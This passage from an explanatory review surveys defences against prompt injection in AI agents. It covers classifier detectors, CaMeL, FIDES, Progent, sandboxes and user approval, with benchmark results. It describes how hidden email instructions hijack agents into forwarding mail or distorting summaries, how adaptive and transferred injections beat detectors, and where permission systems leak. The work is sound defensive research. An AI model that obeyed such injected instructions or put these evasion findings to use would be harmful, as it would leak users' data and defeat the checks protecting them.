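Ball and colleagues defend the theorem's relevance by noting that weaknesses which first seemed artificial have later led to serious attacks. Their example is a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. One precedent doesn't make this construction likely to appear in practice. But the theorem does rule out a vendor's guarantee that a small external filter will make any model safe without examining the model itself.

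### Whether real attackers have these advantages

An attacker who emails an injection to a stranger's assistant does not see the detector's score, and normally cannot try 800 versions on the same person without attracting attention. The adaptive experiments may therefore measure a threat that few users face. Most injections found on the public web are crude, which supports this view for now.

The experiments show that attackers do not need scores. Neither PISmith nor the contest's participants had them, and the participants beat every challenge without knowing which defences they faced. The number of attempts required is also a weaker obstacle than it seems, because the search attacker needed a median of only 21 to 46 queries to succeed against the detectors on Gemini. PISmith needed 15,000 queries for training, but could then write an injection for an unfamiliar task in one attempt.

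Feedback does seem to matter. Participants watched the agent work, and PISmith received the agent's answers. The attackers without memory in the ICML benchmark had 15 attempts and no useful feedback, and none succeeded. An outsider who sends emails and gets no reply is in much the same position, so the objection is reasonable for that attacker.

Classifiers fail against attackers who can practice beforehand. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard or Protect AI's classifier, and anyone can open an account with many commercial agents, attack their own inbox and see exactly what happens. The attacker can then send the finished text to other people. To estimate how well this would work, Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests. The inputs succeeded in 67% of trials against the same model and 12% against the other two models.

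Attackers do best when they can practise on the same system the victim uses. A developer can make that harder by retraining a classifier on private data and not releasing it, but attacks developed on one system sometimes work on another, at rates that vary widely. Inputs that had succeeded against GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had succeeded against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

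Remembering earlier attempts can help the defender too. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defending model started fresh each round, and in 17 of 54 when it kept the earlier conversation. A service that links suspicious messages across a user's sessions might gain a similar advantage against someone who probes it repeatedly, but it would gain much less against an attacker who had practised elsewhere and sent each victim a single email.

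## Limits on an agent's permissions enforced by ordinary code

Developers who expect some attacks to get past every classifier can restrict what a hijacked model can do. The simplest restriction is to withhold a tool, such as the one for sending mail. But many tasks require both reading and sending mail, so researchers have built systems in which ordinary code checks each tool call against rules that the model cannot change.

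### CaMeL plans before it reads

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known of these systems, CaMeL, in 2025. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to split an agent between two models. A privileged model plans the tool calls but never receives outside data. A quarantined model reads the outside data but has no tools. In CaMeL, a program called an interpreter runs the plan. The inbox example would work like this:

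1. The privileged model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches today's messages, has the quarantined model summarise them and shows the user the result.
2. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a small function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and their tags, and either allows or denies the call.
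3. The interpreter fetches the twelve messages and tags them with their source and the people who may read them.
4. The quarantined model reads the messages and writes a summary. It may obey the hidden sentence, but all it can do is return text.
5. The interpreter gives the summary the same tags as the messages and shows it to the user.

No mail leaves, because the program has no step that forwards mail and the messages cannot add one.

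Splitting the models does not protect the user who wants to send an invoice to the accountant, because the plan has to include sending mail. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the tags help, using an example much like this one:

```
message = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the accountant's address", message)
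send_email(recipient=address, attachment=invoice)
```

An attacker who wrote the message can choose the address. But the interpreter has recorded that the address came from an outsider's email, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient will stop the call or ask the user. Claude Code's auto mode classifier cannot make this check because it never receives the tool results.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo. None of the injections that CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without it, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

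*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later tested CaMeL with newer models and teams of agents. It divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under a coordinator and ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. The tests used no policies, so the fixed plans alone produced this reduction.

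In every remaining successful attack, one agent included text from a tool result in its instructions to another agent, whose privileged model then treated the text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and no attack succeeded after that.

On a second benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem better at writing a complete plan before reading any data.

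### FIDES labels information

Microsoft's FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after receiving the last result, and attaches labels to the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the software computes

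readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

and marks the result as trusted only if both pieces are. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one message, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Policies use these labels to decide which calls can run. One policy allows a consequential action only if the model chose it based only on trusted data. Another allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. In the inbox example, the second policy blocks the theft however the attacker words the email, because the outsider is not on the reader list for internal messages.

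The first policy would stop most useful work by an ordinary agent, because once the model has read an outsider's email, every later action counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and gives the model only their names. The model can pass a variable to a tool or query a quarantined model about the variable's contents.

Suppose the user wants the agent to add to the calendar any meeting requested by email. The agent needs to know whether an email contains such a request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, which leaves the attacker one bit of influence over the agent's next step. A developer may decide that this is safe enough for a calendar entry, though an attacker could still get the agent to add an unwanted meeting.

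The table shows the share of clean AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed. The last column gives the share of tasks that Costa and colleagues classified as data-dependent, meaning the right steps depend on what the agent reads. The version they tested did not include the restricted answers.

| Setting | No policies | Policies, ordinary agent | Policies, FIDES | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
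| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5% |
| Travel agency | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 44% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 43% |

Without policies, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent. With policies, none succeeded against either agent, after the researchers excluded cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. The policies therefore provided the security, while the hidden variables recovered some of the lost utility in three of the four settings. Average task completion across the four settings still fell from 84% to 50%, partly because GPT-4o made mistakes with variables. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

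Neither system stops every leak. FIDES controls where data goes, but someone who can see which tool calls the agent makes may be able to infer private information from them. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two similar leaks in their own system.

### Progent restricts tools and their arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks an agent's tool calls against a set of rules, and adding this check requires little or no change to an existing agent. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on its arguments. For the inbox summary, one rule could allow the agent to read messages dated today. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so an attempt to forward mail would fail.

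A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything. It can propose changes as tool results arrive, but those results may contain an injection. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that checks logical statements, to compare the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

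A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Progent requires approval for any policy change that adds permissions. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when every added permission was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the policies, the rate was zero. Only 6% of updates added permissions, so the reviewer had few to check.

The comparison prevents permissions from growing unnoticed, but it does not ensure that the first policy is correct. Suppose that policy lets the agent email an invoice to any address. If the model then reads the false address for the accountant and limits the rule to that address, the new policy allows fewer calls, so it takes effect automatically. Progent checks a call's arguments without tracking where they came from, so it cannot detect this mistake. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues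 that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies.

### An independent test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, which both ran the agent and wrote the policies. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and repeated the experiment three times. Their adaptive attack targeted the model that updates the policy and presented the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised.

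| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Unlike the adaptive attacks on detectors, the adaptive attack here did no better overall than the fixed one. Narisetty and colleagues caution that the low success rate could reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence, because they wrote only one attack, by hand, and its milder wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. The office tasks did not test Progent, because the model ignored the injections there even without protection.

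The researchers also did not test attacks optimised with access to the model's weights, or attacks that use only calls the policy allows. The second omission matters more because such an attack would not need to defeat the check. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools based on this approach.

In this test, Progent also lowered the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

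In November, *guardscope* (2026) described this as the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, but Progent's developers had also run adaptive attacks, which succeeded between 0.5% and 4.2% of the time. There is still far less evidence on these monitors than on detectors, which several teams have tested with trained or automated attackers.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

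A fixed plan works well when the request already determines the steps. To pay a named bill, for example, the agent reads the file and sends the money. But if the user asks the agent to work through a colleague's to-do list, it cannot plan the work until it has read the list.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. (The shares in the FIDES table amount to 20 tasks, but under a broader definition.) A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its original plan. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require replanning and include helpful instructions from outside sources, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first.

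CaMeL completed none of these tasks, according to *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a competing defence. Progent also completed far fewer tasks than it did on simpler benchmarks. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of writing accurate rules for larger sets of tools. AgentDyn tasks offer an average of 33 tools, compared with 20 in AgentDojo.

Enforcing limits in code can also slow an agent down. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL ran much more slowly than defences based on prompts or filters, because it may have to write a program, repair it after errors and call the quarantined model repeatedly. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences for their survey and found that those acting on the agent's execution cost up to three times as much as an unprotected agent. None of the eight combined strong security, high utility and low delay.

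Someone also has to write the policies and decide which sources to trust. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this work, since he still finds Amazon's cloud permissions confusing after two decades in application security. The labels can also be wrong from the start, because the system treats a stranger's text as trusted if the user pastes it into a request.

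Some requirements are hard to express as a check on a single call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must resolve or escalate every security incident before it finishes. The paper's extension to CaMeL checks the whole plan before any tool runs. If the plan could break a rule, the software shows the privileged model how, so that the model can repair the plan.

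None of these systems reliably stops an attack that only distorts the agent's answer. In the CaMeL example, the hidden sentence could make the quarantined model leave out an important email or recommend a fraudulent supplier, and the policy would still let the interpreter show the summary to the user. CaMeL's and Progent's developers explicitly exclude such attacks from the scope of their defences. Progent's developers also exclude attacks that make the agent favour one permitted option, such as the attacker's product, over another.

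### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. The restrictions apply to whatever the agent runs, including scripts it has just written. A coding agent in a sandbox might be allowed to edit only one project folder and download software only from one approved server. If the agent followed an injected instruction to upload the user's passwords to another site, the sandbox would block the connection.

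Anthropic describes its sandbox for Claude Code as safe but demanding to maintain. Developers have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A configuration mistake can also remove the protection without anyone noticing. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that approving every action inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly.

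A network limit controls which services an agent can reach, but not how the agent uses them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in an ordinary-looking message. CaMeL could catch this because it checks the data and recipient of each message. A sandbox can limit the damage from a program that CaMeL's policy wrongly allowed to run, so the two work well together.

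Research on these limits is sparse. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers on agent security. About two-thirds dealt with malicious inputs, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, while only four (4.7%) dealt with weaknesses in the agent's actions, such as tool misuse and sandbox escapes.

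### Asking the user

When the rules don't determine whether an action is allowed, the software can ask the user. This works only if the user reads the request and can judge whether the action is safe. Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests, and when Anthropic planted dangerous commands among such requests, professional testers missed most of the commands.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the agent's request for approval gave the user too little information to judge it. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

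A high approval rate does not show that users trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. It suggests that approval requests should show whether the user can undo an action and give stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse.

Enforced limits can make confirmation more useful by making the questions fewer and more informative. Progent requires approval only for updates that add permissions. CaMeL's tags could let the software show the user that the accountant's address came from an unknown sender, which gives the user a much better reason to pause than a request that only asks for approval to send an email.

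### What counts as a security boundary

Willison argues that a detector that catches 99% of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. He writes that attackers would quickly break into websites whose defences against SQL injection failed that often. On this view, only a limit that the attacker's text cannot change counts as a security boundary. A classifier makes incidents rarer but cannot guarantee that a particular action will never happen.

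Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reports that researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and other organisations recommend designs that prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. For example, an assistant that only sorts mail into folders needs no tool for sending mail, and its developer can list everything it might do wrong.

The case for classifiers is that fixed rules do not suit many of the agents people want to use. A coding agent can use the same tool to run its tests and to delete a database, so allowing the tool is dangerous and forbidding it prevents useful work. Rules about particular commands help, but developers cannot anticipate every script the agent might write. Anthropic presents auto mode as a middle ground between manual review of each action and no protection.

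Permissions also cannot fully express what the user meant. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user had asked. A classifier that compares each action with the request might catch this.

The case for enforced limits is strongest when the developer can define the harm in advance, such as a payment to an unknown account or internal mail sent outside the company. A rule can then block the action however the attack is worded, which makes it a better safeguard than a classifier that sometimes errs. When the harm depends on what the user intended, a classifier may be the only automatic check available, but it can miss attacks and so doesn't provide a firm boundary.

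Most systems will need both permission limits and classifiers, and some evidence suggests that combining different kinds of defence gives more protection. Progent's permission limits cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 4.8% to 0.3% with Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, and from 6.8% to 0.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. These tests used fixed attacks and combined Progent with the model's own resistance instead of a classifier, so they support using permission limits with classifiers only indirectly.

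Costa and colleagues mention that a system could run a document through an injection classifier and relabel it as trusted if it passes, but they warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee that enforced limits provide. An injection that the classifier missed could then trigger actions that the policy would otherwise have blocked. It is safer to let the classifier only remove permissions, for example by stopping a call that the policy allows. Its false alarms will interrupt legitimate work, but an attack that it misses still has to get past the enforced limits.
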